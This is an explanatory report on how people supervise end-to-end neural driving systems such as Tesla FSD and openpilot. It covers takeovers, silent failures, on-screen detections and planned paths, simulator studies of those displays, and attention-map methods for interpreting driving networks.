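# Human monitoring and takeover in supervised driving by learned systems

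## Learned driving systems and the person who supervises them

In a learned driving system, a neural network produces the car's path or its steering and speed commands. Engineers train the network rather than writing its driving rules by hand. They adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the network, until its output resembles recorded examples of good driving. Such networks now drive ordinary cars through city traffic, turning at junctions and changing lanes. They still make dangerous mistakes, so a person in the car, called the supervisor, has to watch the road and the system and take over when the system errs.

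Tesla sells the best-known example, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Version 15 was reaching early-access customers in November 2026 (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*). In Europe, Tesla now calls the product Tesla Assisted Driving, after Germany objected that the old name was misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Mercedes-Benz is opening early access to a competitor, MB.Drive Assist Pro, in a few California cities in December 2026 (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*).

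### From sensors to a planned trajectory

Carmakers publish little about how these products work internally. One exception is *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model that runs on production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The model has about 140 million parameters and is end-to-end, meaning that it is a network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a path for the car.

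Seven cameras around the car take pictures at the same instant, and one or two LiDAR units measure distances with laser pulses, producing a cloud of points in space. Separate parts of the network convert the pictures and the point cloud into features, which are grids of numbers that encode what is present and where. The network then merges both sets of features into a bird's-eye view, a top-down grid of the car's surroundings. Several smaller networks, called heads, each use this grid for one task: detecting objects, predicting how they will move, mapping the road, or planning.

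The planning head also receives the car's own state of motion. It outputs 32 candidate trajectories, each covering the next 6 seconds with 60 points a tenth of a second apart. Each point has a two-dimensional position and a variance for each dimension, which measures uncertainty. A selection head then gives each candidate a confidence score, and the car follows the highest-scoring one, called the planned trajectory. Multiple candidates matter because traffic often allows more than one sensible action. For example, a car behind a stopped van can wait or go around it, but the average of those two paths would run into the van.

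The model repeats all of this ten times a second. At 50 km/h, a 6-second trajectory is about 83 metres long, and the car covers roughly 1.4 metres of it before a new one replaces it. A trajectory that looks wrong may therefore be gone in the next cycle. The score only ranks the 32 candidates against one another, so even the highest-scoring one can be poor.

### Why errors are hard to trace

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how, for about two decades, developers built driving systems from separate modules. Perception found and classified objects, prediction forecast their movements over several seconds, planning chose a path, and control turned the path into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers designed and tuned each module separately and specified exactly what it passed to the next. A module could contain a neural network, but hand-written rules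 connected the modules.

If such a car fails to slow for a cyclist, an engineer can check the log to see what each module passed to the next. If the perception module detected no cyclist, the fault is there. If it located the cyclist correctly but the prediction module wrongly forecast that the bicycle would stop rather than cross, the fault is in prediction. The engineer can then repair or replace the faulty module without changing the others.

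End-to-end training removes these checkpoints, or at least means that engineers can no longer rely on them. Training measures the error in the final output and adjusts every layer of the network, back to the raw input, to reduce it. The intermediate values take whatever form works best for driving, and none of them has to correspond to anything an engineer would call "cyclist". If the car then fails to slow, engineers can't trace the failure to the first wrong value. Repair is also harder because there is no faulty line of code to correct. Engineers have to retrain the network and check that it hasn't become worse at something else.

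The model of Ren and colleagues lies between the extremes. Its extra heads produce a readable list of objects and a map, but its planning head uses the top-down features rather than that list. An engineer may therefore find that the model detected a pedestrian correctly but still planned a path too close to the pedestrian.

Developers accepted this loss to address what Nebot and Berrio Perez call the long-tail problem. Rare situations on the road are practically endless, and nobody can write a rule for each. A network trained on a very large amount of driving often handles situations that no engineer foresaw. Tesla made the change in 2024 with version 12 of FSD, in which a single network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. The car now needs help less often, but it is harder for the supervisor to predict where it will need it. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*,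 a chapter of the Model S manual, warns that the car can suddenly swerve even when conditions look normal and simple.

### Who supervises, and what the levels mean

The usual terms for how a person and a machine share the driving come from *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), by the engineering association SAE. It defines six levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found that this is still the prevalent scheme, although its users do not always find it clear.

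The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is the only one that matters much here. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed on a sustained basis, while the driver watches for objects and events, responds where the system does not, and stays responsible. FSD (Supervised) and its competitors are Level 2 systems. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, uses the same boundary in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. It classes Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems and says that at Level 2 the driver must remain fully engaged at all times.

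An SAE level describes the role that the design assigns to the person, not how well the person or the system performs. For example, SAE says that someone who stops watching the road while using cruise control is still the driver and is neglecting that role. Nebot and Berrio Perez use the trade term "L2++" for systems that can often complete a whole city trip without help, but SAE's scheme has no such level. If the design of such a system relies on a supervising driver, that person must still supervise every trip, however many the system has completed without a fault.

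The person supervising from inside the car is either a test operator or a driver. A test operator is a trained employee who supervises a system under development, sometimes one that its maker eventually wants to run with nobody at the wheel. A driver is a customer in a private car. The logs of Ren and colleagues come from both groups, but their preparation is very different. Tesla asks drivers to watch a tutorial video and pass a short quiz, and anyone who gets an answer wrong can try again. The company also doesn't select its customers for quick reactions. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, describes a July 2026 Tesla advertisement featuring a 93-year-old woman who uses FSD for road trips. Brian White, an injury lawyer whom Osmonbekov interviewed, pointed out that such a customer might want the product because of slower reactions or failing sight,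 which also make a person a poor backup.

The remote assistant of a driverless car has a different job from a supervising driver. DGITM (2024), the French government's transport directorate, quotes a regulation under which a "remote intervention operator" sits outside the vehicle and "shall not drive" it, while the automated system keeps driving. The operator may help when the car is stuck, but safety does not depend on the operator braking within a couple of seconds.

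### What Tesla asks of the driver

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model 3 owner's manual, requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times, particularly near blind corners, at intersections and in narrow places. Where Tesla permits hands-free operation, drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep them empty, and a cabin camera checks their eyes and hands. The driver may override the system whenever "uncomfortable or uncertain about the system's intended course of action". The driver can switch it off by pressing the brake, pressing a button on the steering wheel or turning the wheel with some force, and Tesla recommends practising this somewhere without other traffic.

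Tesla tells drivers never to predict whether FSD will stop or continue at an intersection, because the driver is responsible for that decision. A driver who has watched the car stop correctly at the same intersection fifty times will find this instruction hard to follow.

Drivers still have all of these duties when their hands are off the wheel. ISO's technical specification *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025) gives the driver the same role in hands-on and hands-off systems. It also avoids the term "hands-free", which might suggest that drivers can use their hands for something else. UN rules for hands-on systems require a visual warning within 15 seconds of the driver letting go.

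### See, judge, act

In one example of supervision from the logs of Ren and colleagues, a sanitation worker steps into the car's path, and the planned trajectory does not leave enough room.

The supervisor first has to see both the worker and the car's intention, meaning only its planned trajectory. Many cars draw this trajectory on a screen, and Nebot and Berrio Perez note that a Tesla also gives physical hints before it merges into traffic: the steering wheel begins to rotate and the car creeps forward.

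The supervisor must then judge whether the car's planned path conflicts with what is on the road. This means comparing the plan with their own idea of what a safe car would do. The comparison is difficult because the system constantly replans. A path that runs too close to a worker may swing wide half a second later, after five new plans. Waiting gives the supervisor more information but leaves less room to intervene, because at 50 km/h the car travels about 7 metres every half second.

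Finally, the supervisor has to brake or steer, early enough and hard enough, without causing a different accident. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, considers effective intervention the key to the safety of Level 2 systems but adds that it is "easier said than done". A failure at any step leaves the worker in danger. A supervisor who looks at a phone misses the first step, and one who trusts the car too much may see everything and still wait. ISO's definition of driver readiness similarly distinguishes between availability (being alert and physically able to act), engagement in the driving task, and the intention to intervene.

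### Takeovers and the terms for them

A takeover is the supervisor's resumption of steering, braking or acceleration, whether or not a warning came first. Its immediate purpose is to prevent harm, but developers also want the data it produces. In the fleet that Ren and colleagues studied, each takeover makes the car save the sensor readings, the model's plans and the person's correction, from 30 seconds before the intervention to 30 seconds after it. The team used these segments to retrain the planner. Companies also cite takeovers as evidence of progress. Tesla claims that version 15 of FSD cut critical interventions 25-fold, though Nedelea notes that the company gave no starting figure.

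People take over for many reasons, so the number of takeovers is not the number of crashes prevented. Navigation accounted for 35.8% of the takeovers in the Chinese logs, for instance when the car missed a right turn on its route, which is often just a nuisance. Lane changes accounted for another 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%.

Sometimes the system issues a takeover request, a warning for the human to take control. When FSD cannot steer, it sounds a chime and displays the message "Self-Driving is Aborting", and the driver must take the wheel immediately.

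A silent failure is an error that comes with no warning to the driver. For example, the car may approach a red light without slowing down or sounding an alert. Tesla acknowledges in the manual that FSD may, in rare cases, fail to slow or stop properly for a traffic light or stop sign. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2025 after six reports of crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged ran a red light, and according to Osmonbekov the agency is examining whether the drivers had any warning or enough time to respond. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, reported an incident from August 2026 in which, by the driver's account, FSD did not stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train. This incident would also be a silent failure if no alert sounded.

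Better warnings can only partly solve this, because the software can warn only of problems it detects. It can easily detect a blocked camera, but it cannot warn the driver about an object the network has missed. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, NVIDIA runs a conventional rule-based system alongside its end-to-end model and switches to it when a monitor detects a drop in confidence. This helps with errors that lower confidence, but not when the network is confident and wrong. ISO therefore requires Level 2 drivers to be ready to resume control with or without an alert.

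A disengagement is the logged moment at which the system stops controlling the car. It often coincides with a takeover, as when the driver presses the brake, but not always. A driver may start turning the wheel shortly before the force is enough to switch the system off, so the disengagement is logged later than the driver's first input. Pressing the accelerator in a Tesla overrides the car's speed but leaves FSD engaged, which is a takeover without a disengagement. Tesla warns that the car may not brake for obstacles while the driver does this. When automatic emergency braking intervenes, FSD disengages without any input from the driver.

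A takeover is unnecessary if the system would have handled the situation safely. For example, a driver might see a child waiting at the kerb and brake when the car was about to slow down anyway. This is the right habit for the driver, and Tesla does not count driver-initiated disengagements as improper use. But engineers cannot observe what the car would have done if the driver had not braked, so the log of an unnecessary takeover can look exactly like the log of one that prevented a collision.

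## Showing the system's inputs, detected objects and planned path

A screen that shows the objects the system has detected and its planned path might help a driver judge whether the car is about to slow down by itself. How much it helps depends on how closely each item on the screen is tied to the steering and braking. The planned path comes from the output that controls the car. Boxes around objects often come from side outputs that the network computes alongside the plan, and the planner may not use them. Attention maps and verbal explanations, by contrast, are meant to show why the network produced a particular path.

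### Camera views

The simplest display is the picture from one of the car's cameras. It shows the network's input, so the supervisor can spot a dirty lens or low sun that washes out a traffic light. It doesn't show which objects the network detected or what path it planned.

The screen can also show a sharper picture than the network receives. *AXE* (2026), a technical report on an end-to-end model for a simulated driving challenge, describes a network that takes in images of 512 by 256 pixels and divides each into patches of 16 by 16. Through a lens with a 60-degree field of view, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 42 metres away would be about 18 pixels high, slightly more than the height of one patch. Other networks receive more detailed images. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said in the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that each of Tesla's cameras produces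 a 5-megapixel stream.

### Boxes around objects

A detection head supplies the list of objects that the software draws as boxes. The head in *AXE* has 600 slots, each of which can detect one object from the network's feature map. For each slot, the head outputs a three-dimensional box with a position, size, orientation and velocity, and a score for each of seven classes, including vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle and traffic cone.

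Few scenes contain 600 objects, so most slots don't correspond to anything real. The display software therefore has to draw only the boxes that score above a threshold. A high threshold leaves out some real pedestrians, while a low one shows many objects that don't exist. If the planner doesn't use the list, changing the threshold affects the display but not the driving.

In a modular system, the planner uses the list of detected objects. The *Dreamview Usage Table* explains the developers' display for Apollo, a modular driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The display shows each obstacle's type, speed and predicted movement. It also shows some of the planner's decisions, such as which area the car should avoid, marked as an orange zone. An engineer can follow an object from detection to decision on one screen.

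The connection is much looser in openpilot, driver-assistance software from the company comma that owners add to ordinary cars. One of its networks predicts lane lines, road edges and the position of the vehicle directly ahead, called the lead car. According to comma's release notes, *openpilot 0.11*, these outputs are "only used for visualization" and do not affect the end-to-end driving, apart from a fallback that uses the lead car. Drivers therefore can't reliably judge how well the car is steering from the accuracy of the lane lines on the screen.

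The importance of the lead car's marker depends on the driving mode. In the earlier release that *openpilot 0.10* describes, a conventional rule based on the detected lead car still set the speed in Chill mode, while the end-to-end network set it in Experimental mode. If the car ahead has stopped and the screen shows no marker on it, a driver in Chill mode has a very strong reason to brake. In Experimental mode, the missing marker is weaker evidence that the system won't slow down, because the network may be responding to the stopped car anyway. The lead detector had a known weakness in detecting stopped cars. Its training had ignored 78% of low-speed frames, a share that comma reduced to 52% in that release.

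Tesla's system seems closer to the Experimental mode. Elluswamy said in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* that the network no longer explicitly detects vehicles or road boundaries before driving. Engineers can still prompt the same network to output objects, traffic lights or a map of occupied space, but only the control actions matter in the car, and he called everything else "auxiliary". The talk doesn't cover how Tesla produces the customer's screen. Tesla warns in the owner's manual that the visualization "may not be a holistic representation" of what the system takes into account. The screen also highlights objects that the system is "actively controlling for". These highlighted objects should be more useful to a driver than the others, although the manual doesn't explain how the software selects them.

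Tesla's screen did not always match the car's driving even before the end-to-end network. *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean*, a guide from the enthusiast site Not Tesla App, noted that the car had been reacting to speed bumps for several test versions before the screen began to show them in version 10.4. The screen also showed traffic cones where there were construction barrels or, sometimes, mailboxes.

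The planned path can ignore an object that has a box on the screen, or avoid one that has no box. The boxes still carry some information about the planner when the detection and planning heads share features, as in the model of Ren and colleagues, because both heads will fail if those features contain no trace of a pedestrian. A missing box is therefore a reason for alarm, but it doesn't prove that the planner has missed the pedestrian too.

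Software updates can also change how the car behaves around objects with boxes. When Ren and colleagues retrained their model, they adjusted only the planning and selection heads and froze everything else. After such an update, the detection head would produce the same boxes for the same scene, but the car might pass pedestrians differently. A driver who had spent several months learning the old behavior would have to learn the new one, with nothing on the screen to indicate the change.

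### The planned path

The drawn path is more directly useful because it comes from the planner. The software draws it over a camera image by using the camera's height, angle and lens to calculate which pixel corresponds to each point on the path.

On a flat road, a point at distance *d* appears *fh/d* pixels below the horizon in the camera image, where *h* is the camera's height and *f* is its focal length in pixels. If the camera is 1.4 metres above the road, the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the car is travelling at 50 km/h, the point the car will reach in one second is 14 metres ahead and appears 101 pixels below the horizon. The point it will reach in three seconds appears 34 pixels below, and in six seconds 17 pixels below. The last three seconds of a six-second path take up only 17 pixels of height. That part of the path would give the driver the most notice, but it is the hardest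 to read. A top-down view avoids the problem, but the driver then has to match a map to the road.

The choice of which path to draw also matters. Tesla shows the driving path as a blue line, and Apollo's developers see a green band. Before version 0.10, openpilot's network predicted the path that a human would be driving, which could begin to one side of the car. A separate optimiser then worked out how to reach that path. The network's path therefore differed slightly from what the car would do, and for a time comma drew the optimiser's path instead. According to *openpilot 0.10*, the network's path now starts at the car's current position, which removes the mismatch.

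A planned path drawn as a plain line shows little about when the car will reach each point. If the line covers a fixed number of seconds, it gets shorter when the car plans to slow down, but the driver may not notice this. Some designs show more, such as openpilot's Experimental mode, which colours the path by the planned acceleration at each point.

Another difficulty is that the planned path shows where the car will be, while pedestrians are drawn where they are now. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 4.2 metres in three seconds, which is more than the width of most lanes. By the time the car arrives, someone standing on the drawn path may have left it, and someone on the pavement may have walked into it. Apollo's display addresses this by drawing a line for each obstacle's predicted movement, but the extra lines add clutter and the predictions can be wrong.

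### Uncertainty

Many planners score a set of candidate paths and choose one, which is the path shown on the screen. In *RiSE-Drive* (2026), the scoring network predicts several measures of driving quality for each candidate. Displaying the rejected candidates too could in principle show the supervisor when no path scored clearly higher than the others.

In the model of Ren and colleagues, uncertainty could be measured by the variance at each point, which a display could draw as a band that widens with distance, or by the spread among the 32 candidates. Suppose candidate *i* would put the car at sideways position *yᵢ* three seconds from now and has a share *wᵢ* of the total confidence. The average position is then *m* = Σ*wᵢyᵢ*, and the spread is the square root of Σ*wᵢ*(*yᵢ* − *m*)².

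Suppose the car behind a stopped van has only two candidate paths, one that stays in the lane and one that moves 3 metres to the left. If the model gives them equal confidence, the spread is 1.5 metres. If it gives 95% of its confidence to staying in the lane, the spread falls to about 0.65 metres. The larger spread doesn't mean that the network has misinterpreted the scene, because both paths may be safe. Like NVIDIA's confidence monitor, the spread also can't reveal a confident mistake. If the network has failed to detect a pedestrian, all its candidate paths may run through that person, with a spread close to zero.

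The way engineers build the candidate set also affects how wide it looks. The model in *AXE* uses a vocabulary of 4-second trajectories taken from recorded driving, and when fewer than 256 candidates pass a filter, the highest-scoring rejected ones fill the remaining places. A screen that drew all of them might show a wide fan of paths even on an empty road. Weighting the paths by their scores helps only if engineers have checked that the scores behave like probabilities, so that candidates with a score of 80% are right about 80% of the time.

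Some evidence suggests that drivers can use information about a system's uncertainty. Yang, Inoue and colleagues (2021), in *Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results*, mention an earlier study in which drivers took over better in falling snow when a display showed the system's uncertainty. That display calculated uncertainty from visibility, which drivers could check by looking outside. They can't check disagreement inside a network that way. A single coloured light for confidence also doesn't show whether the doubt concerns the steering, the brake or the accelerator. If the light shows the middle colour most of the time, drivers will probably learn to ignore it.

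### A pedestrian without a box

In one example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. The screen shows boxes around the parked cars but none around the pedestrian, and the drawn path runs through the pedestrian and continues beyond. The table shows this case alongside the other three combinations of box and path.

| On the screen | What the supervisor can infer |
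|---|---|
| Box; path goes round the pedestrian or stops short | The system has detected the pedestrian, and its current plan avoids a collision if the pedestrian stays put. |
| Box; path runs through | The system has detected the pedestrian, but its current plan neither goes round nor stops in time. |
| No box; path goes round or stops short | The plan avoids the pedestrian, either because the planner used information that produced no box or by luck. |
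| No box; path runs through | Nothing on the screen suggests that the car will react. |

In the last case, the supervisor knows that no detection of the pedestrian scored high enough to appear, and that the current plan takes the car across the spot where the person is standing. The supervisor doesn't know whether the next plan, a tenth of a second later, will be different, but should brake anyway, because the worst result is usually an unnecessary takeover, provided no one is following too closely.

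At this speed, a 3-second path reaches 42 metres ahead and a 5-second path reaches 69 metres. The supervisor therefore has at most 3 to 5 seconds from when the path first touches the pedestrian to when the car gets there. Firm braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, takes about 14 metres, so it has to begin at least 1 second before the car would reach the pedestrian. This leaves 2 seconds with the shorter path and 4 with the longer one to notice the conflict, judge it and press the pedal. On a wet road, with braking at 4 metres per second squared, the supervisor has 1.3 or 3.3 seconds.

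A longer path doesn't help if the danger appears late. If the pedestrian steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead, the car is 1.4 seconds away. Even on a dry road, the driver would have to start braking firmly in less than half a second to stop in time.

### An experiment with scripted failures

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether displays of this kind help drivers catch silent failures. The 48 participants, half of them women, were aged 23 to 42, had held a licence for at least two years and were familiar with driver assistance. Each sat in a moving simulator with a 210-degree view while the system drove a city route.

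Every participant faced six silent failures. In three, the hazard was in plain view, such as a construction zone or a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, the hazard was hidden at first. For example, a pedestrian came out from behind an advertising board, which was the only clue. The hazards or the clues to them were visible 8 to 15 seconds ahead, so attentive drivers had time to prepare.

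The researchers divided the participants among four display conditions. One group saw the road with nothing added. Another saw coloured boxes and labels on the objects the system had supposedly detected. A third saw a green line showing the planned path for the next 3 to 5 seconds, with a shaded area for the car's stopping margin. The fourth saw both the boxes and the path. Half of each group drove by day and half by night, with six people in each combination. After each event, the participants rated their situation awareness (how well they had perceived and understood the scene and anticipated what would happen), their trust in the system and how safe they had felt.

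Boxes around detected objects raised situation awareness by 0.61 points compared with no display, on a scale where the average rating was 5.2 and the highest 7. Boxes alone also scored 0.45 points higher than boxes and path together, which Wang and colleagues attribute to visual overload. Showing the planned path mainly affected trust. The average trust rating was 46, and the path alone raised trust by about 16 points and the combined display by about 21.

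The displays had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. The published results cover 218 events, although 48 people with six events each would make 288. Drivers took over in 186 of the 218, about 85%. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which the display influences awareness, which influences the takeover. This indirect effect was significant for all three displays and largest for the boxes. Only the boxes had a clear indirect effect on how early drivers took over.

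The road conditions made a bigger difference. Drivers took over with 0.59 seconds less to spare at night than by day, and with 1.06 seconds more when the hazard was visible from the start than when it was hidden. They also succeeded much less often at night and when the hazard was hidden. The paper's results show that awareness was lower at night than by day, but its discussion describes awareness as higher at night and bases a theory of night-time vigilance on this. Both sections report lower trust at night.

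The indirect effect is weaker evidence than it may appear. The researchers controlled which display participants saw but not how aware they were, and participants rated their awareness after they knew how the event had ended. Someone who has just avoided a pedestrian is likely to remember having been alert, so some of the link between awareness and success may exist because success raised the ratings. The lack of a direct effect is also uncertain, since the researchers calculated that the study had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display.

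A bigger limitation is that the displays were scripted. The researchers recorded themselves driving the routes and added the overlays afterwards. For each failure they left out the box, drew the path through the hazard, or both. Participants had also practised with one such failure beforehand. A missing box on a hazard was a dependable sign that the simulated car would not react, but it isn't in openpilot or a Tesla, where the boxes and markers may be side outputs. The experiment therefore tests how people use a display that accurately reveals a failure, which is more favourable than the situation in a real car.

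Worryingly, participants who saw the planned path trusted the system more, even though they rated their trust after events in which it had failed. Seeing the path may make people comfortable with the car whether or not the plan is good.

### Two other simulator studies

An earlier study of drawn paths, published by Sayaka Ono and colleagues in 2019, had a more encouraging result. The US Department of Transportation's *Driving Simulation Study Showed Trajectory Pointers in Automated Driving Systems Improved Driver* (2024) summarises it. The study also had 48 participants, in two groups of 24. One group had pointers that constantly marked where the car would be in one, two and three seconds. The other was notified only when the trajectory changed. After a simulated expressway drive of about 20 minutes, the researchers looked at what happened when the system failed to detect an obstacle in the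 car's path.

Participants with the pointers took hold of the steering wheel when the time-to-collision was 4.02 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for the others. The summary calls this an 82.7% faster reaction, but that figure is the ratio of the two times minus one, and time-to-collision measures how much time was left, not how long people took to react. The difference of 1.8 seconds is still large, although taking hold of the wheel is only the start of a takeover. The average speed over the 25-kilometre drive was about 75 km/h, at which a car travels 38 metres in 1.8 seconds.

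The summary also includes a 56 to 90% reduction in collisions with either display, but not the baseline for this range. Both groups had a display, so the range can't be a simple comparison between them.

A system that has missed an obstacle doesn't change its trajectory, so the comparison group's display, which announced only changes, would have stayed blank in this failure. The pointers kept showing the car heading straight on. The furthest pointer would touch a stationary obstacle 3 seconds before the collision, but the average participant took hold of the wheel about a second before that. Participants may have extended the pointers' line in their heads, or the pointers may have kept their eyes on the road ahead.

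Yang and colleagues tested a display of boxes around detected objects instead of a planned path. The boxes came from a real object detector that processed the simulator's images 15 times a second. They set the detector to recognise cars, buses and trucks but not motorcycles or traffic cones. Eighteen people aged 20 to 25 took part, some with the display and some without. During the drive, motorcycles and cones appeared in neighbouring lanes, where they posed no danger but an attentive driver could see that the detector missed them. Later, the participant had to intervene when either a car pulled out in front of the participant's car or the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed cones.

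The people with the display didn't intervene faster in either situation, but they learned what the system could recognise. By the end they were significantly less likely than the others to believe that it could recognise motorcycles or deal safely with them. The groups gave similar answers on whether the system could cope with cones, perhaps because everyone had experienced the dangerous situations by then. Their answers about trust also didn't differ significantly, which fits with Wang and colleagues' finding that only displays with a path raised trust.

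### Why the results differ

When a drawn path runs into an obstacle, the driver can see the conflict. A missing box is harder to notice, because the driver has to find the real object first and then realise that no box surrounds it. By then the driver already knows about the hazard, and the display adds only that the car may not react. This probably explains part of the difference Yang and colleagues found between pointers and boxes. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a path projected on the windscreen improved drivers' responses to silent failures. But their own path display had no direct effect on takeovers, so the kind of display can't be the whole explanation.

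Drivers also had more time in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where the hazards or clues were visible for at least 8 seconds, than in Yang and colleagues', where they appeared suddenly. A driver with half a second to spare will look at the road and brake, and no display is likely to speed this up. The studies measured different things as well. Drivers can take hold of the wheel sooner without more of them taking over successfully, particularly when about 85% succeed anyway.

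Boxes may be more useful for teaching drivers about the system than for warning them. Yang and colleagues cite research in which about 40% of vehicle users had not read the owner's manual and the rest had read only half of it. Drivers who have watched the system overlook several motorcycles in the next lane have learned about a weakness that the manual might not have taught them. They can then be ready the next time a motorcycle is ahead, without looking at the screen.

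This benefit also depends on the boxes showing what the planner uses to drive. If the planner uses other information, the driver may learn the weaknesses of a detector that has little effect on the steering. None of the three studies tested an end-to-end model whose boxes and path could be inconsistent in this way.

### The cost of looking at the screen

Some participants in Yang and colleagues' study said afterwards that they had been looking at the display, a separate unit on the dashboard, when the danger appeared. The researchers think this may have delayed them. Wang and colleagues drew the boxes and the path directly over the simulated road, so their participants could look at the overlay and the hazard together. Teslas and other cars with an ordinary screen are more like Yang and colleagues' setup, so the results for overlays on the road are probably too optimistic for these cars.

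At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 metres during a one-second look at a screen. In the case of the pedestrian without a box, the 3-second path left the supervisor 2 seconds before the last chance to brake, and the look would take one of them. The screen could only confirm a decision to brake that the supervisor could already make from seeing a pedestrian close ahead and feeling that the car wasn't slowing.

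Looking at the screen is more useful when the road ahead is clear and the car's planned path isn't obvious, for instance before a lane change or at a fork. The supervisor then has time to look and can learn something that isn't visible outside. In a test car with two crew members, one can watch the screen while the other watches the road. A driver alone has to choose between them, and should watch the road when a hazard is near.

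## Attention maps and the system's stated reasons

An attention map colours the camera picture by how much each part affected the network's output, which the drawn path doesn't show. Some newer driving models also produce a sentence with the path, such as one giving a red light as the reason for slowing down.

Researchers have mostly used attention maps and the system's stated reasons to study networks rather than to help drivers. A driver could use them to decide whether to take over only if they were accurate and quick to understand.

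### How software makes an attention map

*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) distinguishes attention that engineers build into a network from saliency maps, which software computes afterwards.

A network with built-in attention divides the picture into a grid and computes a score *sᵢ* for each location *i*. It then turns the scores into weights:

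*αᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*)

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. With three locations and scores of 2, 1 and 0, they would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network multiplies the features at each location by that location's weight before it computes the steering, so a location with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. The weights are available as soon as the network has run, so the software only has to draw them over the picture.

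Saliency maps also work for networks without built-in attention. The simplest kind uses the gradient:

*h*(*x*) = ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*

The value of *h* at each pixel of the picture *x* is the rate at which the steering output *f*(*x*) would change if that pixel changed very slightly. These rates, or gradients, can differ sharply between almost identical pictures, so a method called SmoothGrad adds random noise to *n* copies of the picture and averages their maps.

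A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes in the input. If a network brakes firmly for a red light, it may brake just as firmly when the light is slightly dimmer. The gradient at the light's pixels would then be close to zero, even though the car is braking because of the light.

Masking avoids this problem. The software blanks out a region *R*, runs the network again and measures the difference:

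*D*(*R*) = |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *R* blanked)|

This takes an extra run for every region. A blank patch is also unlike anything in ordinary driving, so part of the difference may come from the patch itself.

### Kim and Canny's masking test

Earlier work on driving networks had highlighted influential pixels. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) also tested whether each highlighted region actually affected the steering.

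The network was small by today's standards. It used pictures from one front camera, shrunk to 80 by 160 pixels, to predict how sharply to turn. Its first five layers reduced each picture to a grid of 10 by 20 cells, with 64 numbers per cell. A later part, which kept a memory of previous frames, gave each of the 200 cells an attention weight.

The software enlarged these weights to the size of the picture and smoothed them into a heat map. To split the map into regions, the software scattered 500 random points over it, placing more where the weights were higher. A clustering algorithm then grouped nearby points. The software drew an outline around each group, set the pixels inside to zero and ran the network again. It kept the region on the map if the steering prediction got worse and removed it otherwise.

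On recordings from comma, 62% of the regions in the attention maps had no real effect on the steering. On a second set, from a research centre funded by Hyundai, the figure was 58%. Adding attention did not make the steering noticeably less accurate. On the comma recordings, the average error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees, depending on the settings, compared with 2.54 degrees for a similar network without attention.

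Kim and Canny attribute the high failure rate to the network's need to attend to a region before its later layers can rule it out. Road signs often stand among trees and bushes, so the network has to give weight to foliage that turns out to contain no sign. A bright region on the attention map may therefore be one that the network processed and then ignored.

The survival rates count regions, so they don't show how much of the highlighted area remained. The test can also remove too much if the left and right lane markings carry the same information, because blanking either one may change little, so the software could remove both from the map. Because this network controlled only steering, a pedestrian who would make a driver brake without turning could also disappear from the map.

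### Finding an irrelevant cue

An attention map can be very useful when a network performs well in tests for the wrong reason. This happens in imitation learning, in which engineers train a network to copy recorded human driving. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how a network can come to rely on something that accompanies the driver's action but doesn't cause it.

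They illustrate this with an imaginary car whose camera can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, a driver who brakes for a pedestrian usually keeps braking for many frames, and the light is on in nearly all of them. A network can therefore predict braking very accurately from the light alone. When the network is driving, however, the light comes on only after the network has braked. The network approaches a pedestrian with the light off, so it doesn't brake, and the light stays off.

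The usual test on held-out recordings wouldn't reveal this fault, because the light predicts braking well there too. An attention map could, by showing a bright spot on the dashboard and little on the pedestrian. An engineer could then blank out the light and see whether the braking stops.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce another team's measurements from driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One network received overhead pictures and the car's recent positions, while an otherwise identical network received only the pictures. The first network predicted the recorded driving better but drove worse. It averaged 2.94 interventions and 6.49 collisions, compared with 1.30 and 3.38 for the second. The results varied a lot between runs, particularly for collisions.

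An attention map over the images would probably not have shown this problem, because the misleading cue was a list of past positions. Production systems also have inputs like this. For example, the planning head of Ren and colleagues' model receives the car's state of motion. To check such an input, engineers have to alter or remove it and see how the car drives.

De Haan and colleagues proposed a remedy that works in a similar way. They trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then looked for the subset that worked best, either by asking an expert what to do in selected situations or by letting the network act and scoring the result. With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, so 20 inputs give more than a million.

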